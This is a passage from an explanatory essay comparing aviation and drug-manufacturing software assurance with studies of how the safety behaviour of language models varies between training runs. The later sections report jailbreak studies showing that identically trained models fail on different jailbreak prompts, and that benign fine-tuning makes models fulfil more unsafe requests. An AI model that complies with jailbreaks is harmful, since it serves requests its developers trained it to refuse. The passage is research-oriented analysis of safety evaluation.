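The comparison is weaker for rare, dangerous defects. Suppose each group certified 250 aircraft and one aircraft in 1,000 had a fault as serious as the missing bolts. There would be about a 61% chance (0.999^500) that none of the 500 aircraft had such a fault. In that case, neither group could have found one.

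A better test would have both groups inspect the same aircraft separately. If each found 40 defects and only 10 were the same, each group would have found a quarter of the other's defects. This suggests a total of about 160 defects (40 × 40 / 10). Together, the groups would have found 70 and missed about 90. If they had 32 in common, the estimated total would be 50, and together they would have missed only about two. Ecologists use the same calculation to estimate animal populations from two rounds of trapping. It assumes that the groups work independently and that every defect can be found, so it would still undercount problems with bolts hidden behind a panel.

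Inspecting every airliner twice would be expensive, though the FAA could have done it for a sample. Testing an AI model twice would be much easier, because a company and an outside evaluator can each test an identical copy. They could then compare the specific failures they found, which would reveal more than comparing the number of failures.

The alternating weeks still provide better evidence than the three 787 inspections. If Boeing's employees had been approving aircraft without checking them properly, the FAA would probably have noticed fewer findings in Boeing's weeks, provided the findings came from the final checks and there were enough of them. But the employees knew the results would help decide whether they got the job back, so their work in those months may not be typical of what they do now that the comparison has ended.

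The FAA's stronger argument for the change doesn't depend on the comparison. An inspector on the factory floor might see workers opening a door plug, but by the end of the line the wall is closed and an inspector can't see inside it. The FAA says that its inspectors will now spend more time looking for risks earlier in production, and that it will continue to audit Boeing and monitor the company's safety management system. The effect on aircraft safety depends on whether inspectors now cover the later shifts and keep track of what they have checked. The inspector general is also reviewing how the FAA oversees Boeing, other manufacturers and their suppliers, according to the German trade article *US-Verkehrsministerium lässt FAA-Aufsicht über Boeing untersuchen*.

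## How aviation and drug regulators assess software and trained models

MCAS was software, which inspectors check differently from bolts. One aircraft can have four bolts in its door plug and the next can have none, but copies of a program don't vary like this. A mechanic who loads a program onto an aircraft checks the part number, which identifies the exact version, and confirms that the copy is intact.

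The usual way to confirm this is with a checksum, a short number calculated from the whole file. The supplier calculates it for the approved version, and the equipment on the aircraft calculates it again after loading. If the two numbers match, the copy is almost certainly exact, because a randomly scrambled file has only about a one in four billion chance of matching a 32-bit checksum. Someone tampering with the file could choose changes that leave a simple checksum the same, so protection against sabotage requires a cryptographic hash, a longer checksum for which such changes are extremely hard to find.

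A matching checksum is better evidence of conformity than any inspection of a wing, but it provides no evidence that the program works. Regulators assess that by looking at how the manufacturer developed the program.

### How DO-178C works

The main standard for aircraft software is DO-178C, which the American standards body RTCA published in 2011 together with its European counterpart, EUROCAE. Engineers first decide how badly a failure of the software could affect the aircraft. This sets the software's level, and the level sets the number of objectives the developers must meet:

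| Level | Worst effect of a failure | Objectives | How much of the code the tests must exercise |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Catastrophic, such as the loss of the aircraft | 71 | Every condition in a decision, showing that each can change the outcome by itself |
| B | Hazardous, such as serious injuries to a few people | 69 | Every decision, with each possible outcome |
| C | Major, such as a much heavier workload for the crew | 62 | Every statement |
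| D | Minor | 26 | No set amount |
| E | None | 0 | No set amount |

Many objectives concern the links between requirements, code and tests. For example, if a requirement calls for a warning when an aircraft has less than 500 kilograms of fuel, developers must be able to identify the code that produces the warning and the tests that check it. They must also explain or remove any code not linked to a requirement. At Level A, 30 of the 71 objectives require a check by someone other than the person who did the work.

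The level depends on a human judgement about severity, which can be wrong. Boeing classed an unintended activation of MCAS in normal flight as "major" because it assumed pilots would quickly counteract it. DO-178C also can't correct a bad requirement, such as one that let MCAS rely on a single sensor.

Developers can't replace all this with testing, because the failures that matter most are too rare. Regulators expect catastrophic failures to occur less than about once in a billion flight hours. If failures occur at a steady rate *λ* per hour, the chance of seeing none in *t* hours is e^(−*λt*). To show with 95% confidence that the rate is below one per billion hours, a developer would need about three billion hours without a failure, or roughly 340,000 years. A thousand computers running in parallel would still take 340 years, and any fix along the way would create a new version, so testing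 would have to start over.

DO-178C therefore doesn't assign a failure rate to software. The case for using the standard rests on engineering judgement and a good service record. That is weaker support than heat sterilization has from the measured death rate of spores.

### Learning assurance for neural networks

Suppose a company builds a neural network that finds the runway in pictures from an aircraft's camera. The code that runs it is short and mostly multiplies and adds, so processing a single picture might run nearly every line. But the network's behaviour depends on millions of weights, and nobody can trace a particular weight to a requirement.

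The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) has developed an alternative called learning assurance in a series of concept papers, which show companies what future rules may look like but aren't binding. The latest final edition, Issue 02, dates from March 2024. According to *When the Co-Pilot Is an Algorithm* (2026), a blog post about the proposed next edition, EASA accepts that nobody can check every behaviour of a system that learns. Instead, the developer defines the conditions the model has to handle, known as its operational design domain, and collects evidence that it works within them. For the runway finder, these conditions might be paved runways in daylight with at least five kilometres of visibility.

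EASA's *CoDANN II* (2021), a report written with the company Daedalean, sets out the steps for developing a trained model. For a model that detects runways, developers would first collect pictures of runways and mark the runway in each. They would check that the pictures cover all the conditions the model is meant to handle, including awkward cases such as a wet runway under a low sun, and set some aside for testing. Next, they would choose the type of network, the training settings and the measures of success. Then they would train the model and test it on the pictures they had set aside.

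The model that runs on the aircraft may be a converted version of the one developers trained. For example, the aircraft's computer might store each weight in 8 bits instead of 32, which rounds it to one of 256 values. Developers therefore have to verify the converted model too. The process also includes an independent check of the data and training, and ends with a check that the system meets its original requirements.

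### Two kinds of stability

EASA's objectives cover the stability of the learning algorithm and of the trained model, and these are different properties.

A learning algorithm is stable if small changes in training lead to a similar model. The runway company could study this by retraining its network after replacing some pictures, adding a few labelling errors or choosing different random starting weights. This comes close to measuring run-to-run variance, which the next section examines for safety training.

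The company would need to compare more than the models' scores, because two models with the same score can fail on different pictures. Suppose two runs produce models that each find the runway in 99% of the test pictures. They may behave almost identically if they fail on the same pictures, but if they have no failures in common, one model succeeds where the other fails in 2% of the pictures.

Learning theory defines stability more strictly. An algorithm is *β*-stable if replacing any one training example changes the model's loss, a measure of how wrong its answer is, by at most *β* on any input. Averaged over possible training sets, the model's expected loss on new data is then at most *β* higher than its loss on the training data. A very stable algorithm therefore can't do well on its training examples merely by memorising them. This result assumes that the new data come from the same source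 as the training data, and it is hard to establish a useful value of *β* for a large network.

Studying retraining is useful even though the manufacturer submits only one set of weights and can test it directly. If a few labelling errors can noticeably change the model, undetected errors may already have changed the submitted weights. The developers will also probably want to retrain the model one day, and if the algorithm is unstable, the old results would be a poor guide to the new ones.

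The trained model's stability concerns its inputs. If two pictures are nearly the same, the model should put the runway in nearly the same place. Developers can write this as

‖*f*(*x*) − *f*(*x*′)‖ ≤ *ε* whenever ‖*x* − *x*′‖ ≤ *δ*,

where *x* and *x*′ are the pictures, *f* gives the position of the runway, *δ* is the largest difference between pictures that the requirement covers, and *ε* is the largest acceptable change in the answer. For instance, the company might require that shifting every pixel by up to one level of brightness never moves the runway by more than two pixels.

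Testing can't cover every case here either. A 100-by-100-pixel greyscale image has about 3^10,000 versions in which each pixel stays the same or moves one level up or down. Mathematical methods can sometimes bound a network's outputs for all of these versions at once, but this gets much harder as networks grow. Where these methods don't work, developers have to test a sample of changes, which may find a small change that sharply alters the output but can't rule one out.

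A training algorithm that produces similar models on every run can still produce models whose output changes too easily with small changes in the input. Ten training runs might give ten nearly identical networks that all mistake a road for a runway when a shadow falls across the road, and comparing the networks would not reveal the problem. The reverse is also possible, since ten networks might each give steady answers but disagree with one another about where the edge of a snowy runway is.

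Methods for checking the stability and robustness of algorithms and models are still developing. EASA's research project MLEAP has a task on verifying both properties, and EASA has already used early results from the project in the concept papers.

### Where the aviation rules stand

In 2025, EASA proposed detailed specifications for trustworthy AI in response to the EU AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems. The proposal, NPA 2025-07, is the first step towards formal rules. It covers systems that assist people or work with them, according to Avionics and Testing Innovations' *EASA’s first regulatory proposal on Artificial Intelligence for Aviation is now open*. EASA planned a second proposal for 2026 to build the framework into the rules for particular areas of aviation, and left generative AI for later. Halldale's *Navigating the Runway* reports that the first proposal initially limits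 how critical a function AI may perform and prevents safety-related systems from continuing to learn in service.

In June 2026, EASA also released a proposed Issue 03 of the concept paper for ten weeks of consultation. It extends the paper to cover reinforcement learning and systems that operate with little or no human involvement. In September, AVweb's *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* still described Issue 03 as the latest version.

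Engineers from industry, government and universities have been writing a matching standard since 2019 through EUROCAE and SAE International, an American standards body. EUROCAE's *Open Consultation for ED-324* (2025) invited comments on the draft that August. SAE International and EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), a set of slides by their joint committee, gave a target publication date of June 2026, but it isn't clear whether the committee met it. EUROCAE had scheduled a companion report for June 2027 on reinforcement learning, which AI developers use in post-training.

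### Annex 22 and AI in drug factories

Drug makers can use similar models on the production line, for example to check a photograph of each vial for splinters of glass. In July 2025, the European Commission and PIC/S, an international group of medicines inspectorates, published draft rules for AI in drug manufacturing. The draft, *Annex 22*, would be added to the EU's manufacturing guide, which already contains the validation rules of Annex 15. It covers "critical" uses, which directly affect patient safety, product quality or data integrity.

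The draft allows only static, deterministic models in these uses. A static model does not change during use, and a deterministic model always gives the same output for the same input. The draft excludes generative AI and large language models by name. A company may use them for less important work if a qualified person is responsible for checking that the output is suitable.

A deterministic model could still reject a vial in one photograph and accept it in another taken a moment later, because the two pictures differ slightly. Preventing that requires the second kind of stability in EASA's objectives, where small changes in the input don't change the result. The draft also has no equivalent of EASA's objective on the learning algorithm, so a company wouldn't have to check whether a second training run gives a similar model.

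Instead, the draft relies heavily on testing the finished model. An expert in the manufacturing process describes the inputs the model will receive, including rare variations, and the company divides them into subgroups, such as types of defect, where relevant. The expert also sets the pass marks before testing starts. The model must do at least as well as the process it replaces, so a company that now uses human inspectors needs to know how many defects they catch.

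The test set must be large enough to give adequate statistical confidence overall and in each subgroup. Suppose the company wants to show with 95% confidence that its model catches at least 99% of vials with glass splinters. If it allows no misses, it needs 299 such vials. The calculation is the same as for sterility tests.

The company must also keep the test data away from the people who train the model. It has to restrict access, log every access and keep no copies elsewhere. Someone who has seen the test data normally can't help with training. If a company is too small to keep these roles separate, that person may work on training only alongside a colleague who hasn't seen the data. A vial used in training normally can't appear in the final test, even in a new photograph.

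Companies must also record how many times they have used the test data. Suppose developers make 20 models that each catch 95% of defective vials, and test them all on 500 defective vials. Some will score higher than others by chance. If the models' errors are unrelated, the best score will be about 97% on average, although no model is better than 95%. The developers could report that score honestly, but it would still be misleading. AI developers face the same problem if they train many versions of a model and release the one with the best score on a safety test.

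Finally, a reviewer has to check which input features led to the model's decisions. If a heat map shows that the model rejects vials because of a scratch on the conveyor belt, a good score doesn't mean much.

Language models fit these rules badly. In an opinion piece, *Europe Tried to Ban Generative AI From Critical GMP*, Drapeau (2026) points out that users who don't know what a model was trained on can't prove that their test data are independent of its training data. The model's explanations may also be rationalisations after the fact, and the probabilities it assigns to words don't measure whether a statement is true.

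### What happened to the draft

The consultation on the draft Annex 22 closed in October 2025 and drew about 1,300 comments, according to Pharmaceutical Online's *What Europe's Draft Annex 22 Actually Asks Of Human Oversight Of AI*. In February 2026, EMA expected to finish the annex by the end of the year. EMA's *Final Minutes* (2026) show that by June, publication had slipped to early 2027. The annex was still a draft when the Pharmaceutical Online article appeared on 4 November 2026.

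The exclusion of generative AI may not last. EMA's *Good manufacturing practice*, the page for a workshop on 30 June and 1 July 2026, notes that the comments suggested support for allowing these models. The agency asked experts how it could accommodate adaptive and probabilistic models, and how to validate a model that keeps changing. It also asked how the safeguards around a model could stay effective after retraining, and whether some critical decisions are unsuitable for generative AI whatever the safeguards. EMA had not settled on answers when it announced the workshop.

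### When a model changes

All three approaches fix a version, gather evidence about it and control later changes:

| | DO-178C | EASA's learning assurance | Draft Annex 22 |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the company freezes | The program and its settings | The trained model, as converted for the aircraft | The trained model |
| Main evidence | Requirements traced to code and tests | Suitable data, controlled training, and tests across the operational design domain | Tests on independent data |
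| After a change | Engineers work out what it affects and repeat those checks | Developers verify the new version before use | The company decides whether to retest and must fully justify a decision not to |

None of these regulators automatically treats a retrained model as an entirely new product. In aviation, it is a change to a design that already has a type certificate. In a drug factory, it goes through change control, the same procedure a company would use for a new blender. Someone still has to decide how much of the old evidence applies, because a checksum shows only that the weights have changed.

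Limiting retesting after a change is harder for a trained model than for ordinary software. If a programmer corrects the fuel warning, engineers can trace which other functions use that code and retest only those. Retraining can change every weight, so adding 500 pictures of snowy runways might improve the runway finder in winter and make it worse at dusk. The developers would therefore have good reason to repeat the tests across the whole domain. They could reuse much of the test plan and perhaps the hardware checks. But if they chose the new training pictures because of failures in the last test, they should also collect some new test pictures.

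A model may also need a new assessment when it is used at a new site, even if its weights stay the same. In the Pharmaceutical Online article, the consultant Sachin Bhandari describes a client that used AI to rate the seriousness of manufacturing problems. The client had trained the model on data from a factory that made sterile products, then also used it at a packaging site. The model relied on words such as "sterile" and rated problems as low or medium risk when those words were missing, even though some should have been high. Staff approved every rating because each looked plausible. Reviewers noticed the pattern only when they compared several months of results. The client now requires a formal change and an assessment before anyone uses the tool at a site that was not included in its training data.

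The draft annex would cover this kind of change because it requires companies to evaluate changes to the process around a model as well as to the model itself. It also requires them to keep checking that the inputs stay within the range the companies originally described.

### Models without a defined range of use

These rules are for narrow models. Engineers can list the conditions in which a runway finder will operate, and they can measure how far its answer is from the real runway. Even so, choosing representative test pictures takes a lot of work. A general chatbot accepts almost any text, and its users will give it tasks that its developers never considered. Some will search for inputs that make it misbehave. No test set could represent all these inputs in the way Annex 22 requires, and many of the tasks have no earlier process whose performance could set the pass mark.

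According to *When the Co-Pilot Is an Algorithm*, EASA's proposed Issue 03 includes language models but strictly limits how critical their role may be. It treats artificial general intelligence, meaning a system that could do almost any intellectual task, as beyond what anyone can currently certify. A company could bring a language model closer to meeting these rules by giving it one narrow job, such as sorting maintenance reports into ten categories, and testing it only for that. The evidence would then apply only to that job, not to the same weights used in a general chatbot.

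## Seventy-five pretraining runs given the same safety training

The company with the runway finder could test its learning algorithm by training a second network and checking whether both networks failed on the same pictures. Chang, Kuo and colleagues (2026) ran a similar test on language models in *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks*. They took models from 75 pretraining runs, gave them all the same safety training and compared which requests the finished models refused.

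The researchers used jailbreaks, which are prompts meant to get a model to do something its developers trained it to refuse. Evaluators usually test one set of weights on such prompts and attribute the failures to the training recipe. But if another run of the same recipe produces a model that fails on different prompts, some of the first model's failures come from that particular run rather than the recipe.

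Researchers had repeated pretraining before, but not to study refusals. Sellam, Yadlowsky and colleagues (2021), in *The MultiBERTs*, repeated the pretraining of BERT, a model that analyses text rather than writing it. Van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues (2025), in *PolyPythias*, added 45 runs to a family of models that write text, bringing the total to ten seeds at each of five sizes. The results were largely stable, with some exceptions. Other researchers had shown that two runs can get nearly the same overall score and still disagree on individual questions. With BERT, though, changing the pretraining seed caused less disagreement on ordinary tasks than changing the seed for the later training on the task. None of these models had learned to refuse anything, so this work couldn't show whether safety training makes models from different runs fail in the same places.

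### Three runs of each recipe

The pretrained models came from *DataDecide* (Magnusson, Tai and colleagues, 2025), a public collection built to test how well small experiments predict which text makes the best training data. The collection covers 25 data recipes, each a different selection of text, and 14 model sizes, from 4 million to 1 billion weights. At the largest size, each recipe has three full runs on 100 billion tokens (short pieces of text). The three runs for each recipe differ only in their seed, which sets both the starting weights and the order of the text.

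Chang and colleagues gave each of these 75 base models the same post-training twice, producing 150 models. Both runs for a given base model started from the same weights, and the only planned difference between them was the seed that set the order of the examples.

The post-training followed a recipe from the research institute Ai2. In the first stage, the models learned from about 866,000 examples of good answers, roughly one in eight of which concerned safety. In the second, training on about 378,000 pairs of answers raised the chance of the better answer in each pair relative to the worse one.

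Two models built on the same base model are like the two halves of a donor's cells in the CAR-T experiment, so any difference between them comes from post-training or measurement. Two base models trained with the same recipe are more like cells from two donors who meet the same requirements.

The researchers then collected 20 responses from every model to each of 3,212 jailbreak prompts, about 9.6 million responses in all. They took the prompts from public test sets and removed any that overlapped heavily with the post-training data. WildGuard, a language model used as an automated judge, classified each response as a refusal or a non-refusal. Below, "failure" means any response that isn't a refusal, even if it contains nothing harmful.

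### Do two models fail on the same prompts?

In this invented example, the numbers show how often three models fail on five prompts:

| Prompt | Model A | Model B | Model C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0% | 5% | 20% |
| 2 | 20% | 15% | 0% |
| 3 | 50% | 55% | 80% |
| 4 | 80% | 75% | 50% |
| 5 | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Average | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| Correlation with model A | 1 | 0.99 | 0.81 |

All three models fail half the time, but B's failures match A's more closely than C's do. The correlation in the last row measures this. It is 1 when two models' rates rise and fall together perfectly, and 0 when there is no such relationship.

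To compare A with C, we subtract the average of 50 from every rate and multiply A's result by C's for each prompt. The products add up to 1,500 + 1,500 + 0 + 0 + 2,500 = 5,500. A's squared differences from 50 add up to 6,800, and so do C's. Dividing 5,500 by 6,800 gives 0.81.

Real measurements are noisier because a model may refuse a prompt once and answer it the next time. In *The Instability of Safety*, Larsen (2025) gave several models the same prompts repeatedly. At a common setting for random variation, which Chang's team also used, 12% to 24% of prompts got both refusals and answers, depending on the model. With that variation turned off, 5% to 12% still did, partly because the automated judge was inconsistent.

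With only 20 responses per prompt, then, even two identical models would correlate at less than 1. Chang and colleagues corrected for this by splitting each model's responses into two halves and checking how well the halves agreed. This gives the model's reliability, *ρ*, which is 1 if there is no sampling noise. The corrected correlation between models A and B is

*r* / √(*ρ*_A × *ρ*_B),

where *r* is the correlation before correction. In one recipe, for example, models that shared a base model had an average correlation of 0.930 before correction. Their reliabilities were around 0.945, and 0.930/0.945 is 0.984.

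### The run matters more than the recipe

The table gives the average corrected correlation for each kind of pair. For prompts on which one model failed at least nine times in ten, the last column shows how often the other model did too.

| What the two models have in common | Correlation | Reliable failures they share |
|---|---|---|
| The same pretraining run | 0.984 | 75% |
| The same recipe, but different pretraining runs | 0.811 | 61% |
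| Neither the recipe nor the run | 0.779 | 59% |

Changing the pretraining run lowers the correlation by 0.173. Changing the recipe as well lowers it by only another 0.032, less than a fifth as much. The averages came out in this order in all 25 recipes. No pair of models from one run had a correlation below 0.966, and no pair from two runs of one recipe had a correlation above 0.857. (Using the same seed for a second pretraining run barely helps, as a later section explains.)

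Models from different runs mostly differ in how often they fail on a given prompt. Complete reversals, where one model fails at least 90% of the time and the other at most 10%, occur on only about seven of the 3,211 prompts for a typical pair from the same recipe. Models that share a base model showed one reversal in more than 240,000 comparisons.

Correlations are high even between recipes because nearly all models refuse certain prompts and fail on certain others. The researchers removed much of this common pattern for 1,212 prompts made up of recurring parts. They estimated how much each part usually affected a model's failure rate and subtracted that effect. The remainders correlated at 0.946 between models from the same pretraining run, but at only 0.421 between models from two runs of the same recipe and 0.365 between models from different recipes.

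The remaining pattern is distinctive enough to identify a run. The researchers took one model from each of the 75 runs as a reference and tried to match the other 75 models to them by comparing failures. They matched every model correctly, and were right 98% of the time with only 50 randomly chosen prompts. They were much less successful at identifying the recipe of an unfamiliar run, getting 24 out of 50 right. An inspector might one day use such a test to check a company's claim about which base model it used, although the company could change the post-training to disguise the base model.

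These results mean that a list of one model's failures is an incomplete guide to the failures of a model from another run of the same recipe. Among 91 types of attack, the most effective one was the same for both models in 67% of pairs from the same pretraining run, but in only 27% of pairs from different runs. Chang and colleagues suggest that each new pretraining run may need its own adversarial testing.

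### How often models fail

The recipe has a larger effect on how often a model fails. Suppose one recipe makes a model fail 5 percentage points more often than another on every prompt. That raises the failure rate but doesn't change the correlation between the two models, because the same prompts remain the hardest.

To measure this effect, the researchers calculated each model's average failure rate and divided the variation between models into three parts. By the judge's count, the standard deviation was 3.5 points between recipes, 2.7 between runs of one recipe, and 2.1 between post-training seeds. Their squares, called variances, are about 12.3, 7.3 and 4.4. Variances from independent sources can be added, so the recipe accounts for about half of the total variance.

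The judge often mistook refusals for failures, so the researchers had people check a sample and then corrected the rates. This lowered the average failure rate from 53% to 28% but barely changed the shares:

| Source of variation | Share of variance | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Data recipe | 49% | 12% to 70% |
| Pretraining run | 32% | 16% to 59% |
| Post-training seed | 19% | 11% to 37% |

The intervals are so wide that the pretraining run could matter more than the recipe here too. Which of the two has the larger share also depends on the judge. With a second automated judge, the recipe's share fell to 23% and the run's rose to 49%. On harmless prompts, where a refusal is a mistake, the recipe accounted for 12% and the run for 72% under the main judge's labels.

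It is therefore fairly safe to conclude that the recipe affects the rate of failure more than it affects where the failures lie, but not that it is the main influence on the rate. Even in the table above, the two kinds of chance variation together account for about half of the variance in the rate. A true attestation that a developer followed one of these recipes would leave that half unexplained.

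### Judging a recipe by one model

A developer who trains only one model from a recipe can't tell whether it is typical. The usual error in treating its failure rate as the recipe's average is the combined spread from the pretraining run and the post-training seed:

√(2.7² + 2.1²) ≈ 3.4 percentage points.

Without rounding the inputs, Chang and colleagues get 3.44 points, with a 95% interval from 2.96 to 3.88. The averages of the 25 recipes have a standard deviation of 3.5 points, so the error from relying on one model is about as large as a typical difference between recipes.

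To test how often this would mislead someone choosing between recipes, the researchers also compared every pair of recipes using one model from each. In 23.4% of these comparisons, the model with the lower failure rate came from the recipe with the higher average failure rate across its six models. The order was wrong 45% of the time when the averages were less than 1 point apart, close to the 50% expected by chance, and 0.6% of the time when they were at least 8 points apart. The six-model averages are themselves estimates, so ranking by them can also be wrong.

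More pretraining runs reduce the error faster than more post-training. With *b* base models, each post-trained *k* times, it is

√(2.7²/*b* + 2.1²/(*bk*)).

Post-training one base model four times reduces the error only to 2.93 points. Post-training two base models once each reduces it to 2.43, and using three reduces it to 1.99. Repeating the post-training of a single base model can't reduce the error below the 2.7 points that come from its pretraining run. The researchers calculate that reducing it to 1 point would take 12 pretraining runs.

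Three runs of one recipe are no better than three batches of tablets for estimating how much results vary. The interval above is much narrower because it draws on 25 recipes with three runs each. But it estimates the variation for a typical recipe, and any particular recipe could vary more or less.

The same spread affects how many runs would meet a release limit. Suppose a recipe's models fail 50% of the time on average by the judge's count, and a treaty sets a hypothetical limit of 55%. With a standard deviation of 3.44 points, process capability (Cpk) is 5/(3 × 3.44), or 0.48. If the results follow a bell curve, about 7% of runs would exceed the limit even if the developer followed the recipe faithfully. The calculation shows how repeated runs can help estimate *p*, the share of faithful runs that end in an unacceptable model.

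### Smaller models and different safety data

The researchers repeated the comparison with models of 150 million and 300 million weights from one recipe. Changing the pretraining run lowered the correlation by 0.204 and 0.211, compared with 0.171 for that recipe's models with 1 billion weights. They had predicted that this effect would shrink steadily as models got larger, which might have suggested that much larger models vary less. But they couldn't distinguish the effects at the two smaller sizes, and when they counted only responses that the judge considered harmful, the effect grew with size, from 0.064 to 0.114 to 0.165. Neither trend is a sound basis for predicting how frontier models behave.

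They also replaced the safety data in the first stage of post-training with the same number of examples from other public sources. In the main recipe, changing the pretraining run lowered the correlation by 0.178 with the new examples and 0.175 with the old ones, so the effect doesn't depend on one set of safety examples.

However, the new examples greatly changed where the failures were. When two models came from the same pretraining run but learned from different safety examples, their correlation was 0.558, far below the 0.811 for two runs with the same safety training. The average failure rate also fell from 49% to 25% by the judge's count. Chang and colleagues had expected a correlation above 0.811, and they now limit their main claim to models with the same post-training.

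Most of the change came from 2,000 prompts in a test set whose creators had also supplied many of the original safety examples. The correlation was 0.390 on those prompts and 0.821 on the other 1,212. Removing examples that resemble a test can apparently change its results a great deal. This part of the study used only one alternative set of examples and mostly one recipe, but it suggests that the safety data would belong on any list of essential variables for a training procedure.

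### Checking the judge

Models from the same pretraining run often write nearly identical responses. If the judge mislabels one response, it will probably mislabel the others the same way, which could make the models look more alike than they are.

To check this, two of the researchers labelled 1,200 responses from four models without knowing which model had written each response or what the judge had decided. Each model had answered the same 100 prompts three times. By their labels, the average correlation was 0.635 for models from the same run and 0.479 for models from different runs, a difference of 0.156 (95% interval 0.036 to 0.294). Both correlations are low partly because three responses per prompt give a noisy estimate, which the researchers didn't correct for here. The judge's labels for the same responses gave a difference of 0.203.

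This is reasonable evidence that the judge didn't create the effect, but the judge could have exaggerated it. The interval for the exaggeration runs from −0.060 to 0.157, so the data don't rule out an exaggeration as large as the human result.

The two labellers were not independent of the study. One had registered its predictions, and when the two disagreed, the final label matched that person's choice about twice as often as the other's. The difference still appeared in each person's own labels, at 0.144 and 0.124. Independent labels on more models would make this check much stronger.

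### Predictions, and a rule the researchers broke

Chang and colleagues wrote down their predictions and how they would interpret the results before each experiment, much as drug companies do in a qualification protocol. They predicted that the recipe would affect where failures lie at least as much as the pretraining run does, but they found that the pretraining run had the larger effect. Because this result contradicted their prediction, it is less likely that they searched through many analyses for the answer they wanted. They also list the analyses they chose after seeing data.

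They didn't follow every rule they had set. Before the main experiment, they tried to reproduce Ai2's post-training on one of Ai2's own base models. Their plan required refusal rates within 3 percentage points of Ai2's on each of seven sets of prompts. If they missed this target, they were supposed to stop and find out why. They clearly missed it on one set, with a difference of 5.2 points, but went ahead with the main experiment before finding the cause.

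Their reasons are sensible. Two of their own models that differed only in post-training seed were 5.6 points apart on the same prompts, so the limit was tighter than the ordinary variation in the process. A follow-up experiment found the gap was within the range different seeds produced. But a drug company's quality unit would want to settle such a question before production continued. If a standard for AI training sets a limit before anyone has measured run-to-run variance, it can reject a faithful run.

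The researchers also tried to predict a model's unusual failures by examining its base model before safety training, but the predictions were less accurate than their target. They therefore have no equivalent of the blood-cell ratio that may predict a failed CAR-T batch.

### How far the results apply

The study is a preprint dated 27 October 2026, released before formal peer review. The researchers have published their code, the weights of the post-trained models and the judge's labels, so others can repeat much of the analysis. They didn't release the models' responses, but anyone with the weights can generate new ones.

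All the models belong to one family and have at most 1 billion weights, far fewer than the largest commercial models. Even after correction for the judge's mistakes, they failed about 28% of the time. A model with much stronger safeguards would fail less often, and its failures might cluster on the same few prompts in every run or differ even more between runs. The experiment also covers only refusals of known prompts, so it provides no direct evidence about behaviour that appears in rare circumstances or that tests can't recognise.

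The researchers left out reinforcement learning as well. Ai2's recipe ends with two reinforcement learning stages, which add no safety data, but other developers use reinforcement learning to shape how their models respond to dangerous requests. That could make models from different runs more alike by training them towards the same behaviour, or add another source of random variation.

Repeating the experiment at a larger scale would be expensive. Pretraining one model with 1 billion weights took about 745 chip-hours on Nvidia H200s, while post-training one took about 30. Chang and colleagues cite another team that pretrained ten models with 7 billion weights, using about 15,000 chip-hours per model on the older A100. Repeating the later stages of training takes much less computation, so most of the evidence on run-to-run variance in safety comes from those stages.

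## Repeated fine-tuning and reinforcement learning runs

Fine-tuning means giving a trained model further training on a smaller set of examples. A company might fine-tune a general chatbot to answer customers' questions about insurance. To see how much the results of fine-tuning vary, researchers can start several runs from the same weights and change only the seed.

According to *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026), Dodge and colleagues fine-tuned BERT models 2,100 times in 2020 and got substantially different results when they changed only the random seed. Their experiment doesn't show how much results vary between runs of larger models, or whether those models' safety varies too.

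### Fine-tuning one model five times

Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues (2025), in *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*, fine-tuned two small models, one from Meta and one from Mistral, on two collections of ordinary questions and answers. Each collection had 14,624 examples and nothing about safety. They trained five versions of each model on each collection, using different seeds, and gave every version 440 unsafe requests. The harmfulness score is the share of these requests that a version fulfilled, as judged by another language model.

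Fine-tuning on innocuous examples made the models substantially more harmful in every case, but the size of the increase depended on the seed. The most extreme case was Meta's model after four passes through one collection. Its scores ranged from 0.73 to 0.82, which means it turned down 27% of the unsafe requests with one seed and 18% with another.

Some of that range is measurement noise. If every answer were an independent draw, the scores of five identical models would span about 5 points on average. The real figure would be smaller because models answer many requests the same way every time. The 9-point range is also the widest the researchers found across several models, collections and lengths of training, so it isn't typical.

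Meta's model was more harmful on average when the researchers allowed more randomness in its answers, but the ranges overlapped so much that a team that tested only one model per setting could have concluded the opposite.

Kirouane and Petrocheilos (2026), in *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language*, came close to making this kind of mistake. They were fine-tuning a model with 36 billion weights to reason in Greek, and for several weeks they interpreted small differences in its test score as effects of better or worse training data. Then they repeated one run twice, changing only the seed:

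| Seed | Average test score | Answers not in the requested format | Reasoning in Greek | Typical length of reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 42 | 76.2 | 10% | 100% | 132 words |
| 43 | 68.7 | 41% | 100% | 148 words |
| 44 | 76.4 | 3% | 100% | 152 words |

The scores differed by 7.7 points, more than any effect of data or method the researchers had measured from a single run. They withdrew five conclusions. They calculated that detecting their largest effect, 6.3 points, would take about 11 runs of each recipe, and detecting an effect of 3.2 points would take about 40.

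Kirouane and Petrocheilos suggest that roughly one run in three goes wrong in this way, but one bad run out of three is compatible with a true rate from about 1% to 91%. The language of the reasoning, which the fine-tuning was meant to change, didn't vary between seeds. But its score was 100% and couldn't have gone any higher, so the fairly steady length of the reasoning is better evidence that some properties stay stable when the seed changes.

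### Three reinforcement learning runs

Chance affects reinforcement learning more than fine-tuning on fixed examples, because the model learns from its own attempts. If those attempts differ early on between two runs, the runs are soon training on different data.

In *Why2Speak*, Mendi and Bent (2026) trained a model to decide when an assistant should speak up in a group conversation. The model wrote out its reasoning before each decision. To test whether the decisions depended on that reasoning, the researchers cut it off halfway and measured the share of decisions that changed. Then they repeated the measurement with the reasoning replaced by neutral text of the same length. If the content matters, half of the real reasoning should preserve more decisions than the neutral text does. The difference between the two shares, which they call the dependence gap, was 12.6 percentage points before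 reinforcement learning.

They then trained three models with a reward for correct decisions and three with an extra reward for depending on the reasoning:

| Reward | Run 1 | Run 2 | Run 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct decisions only | +4.6 | −7.0 | +11.0 |
| Correct decisions and dependence on reasoning | +8.0 | +11.0 | +6.3 |

With the simpler reward, the gap changed sign between runs. Each of the three results was statistically significant when Mendi and Bent tested it over many conversations, so a team that had trained only the second model could have reported with confidence that the model's reasoning made decisions less stable than meaningless text did. A team that trained one model with each reward could also have found either reward better, since the extra reward is ahead by 18 points in the second runs and the simpler one is ahead by 4.7 in the third.

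### Why the run is the unit of analysis

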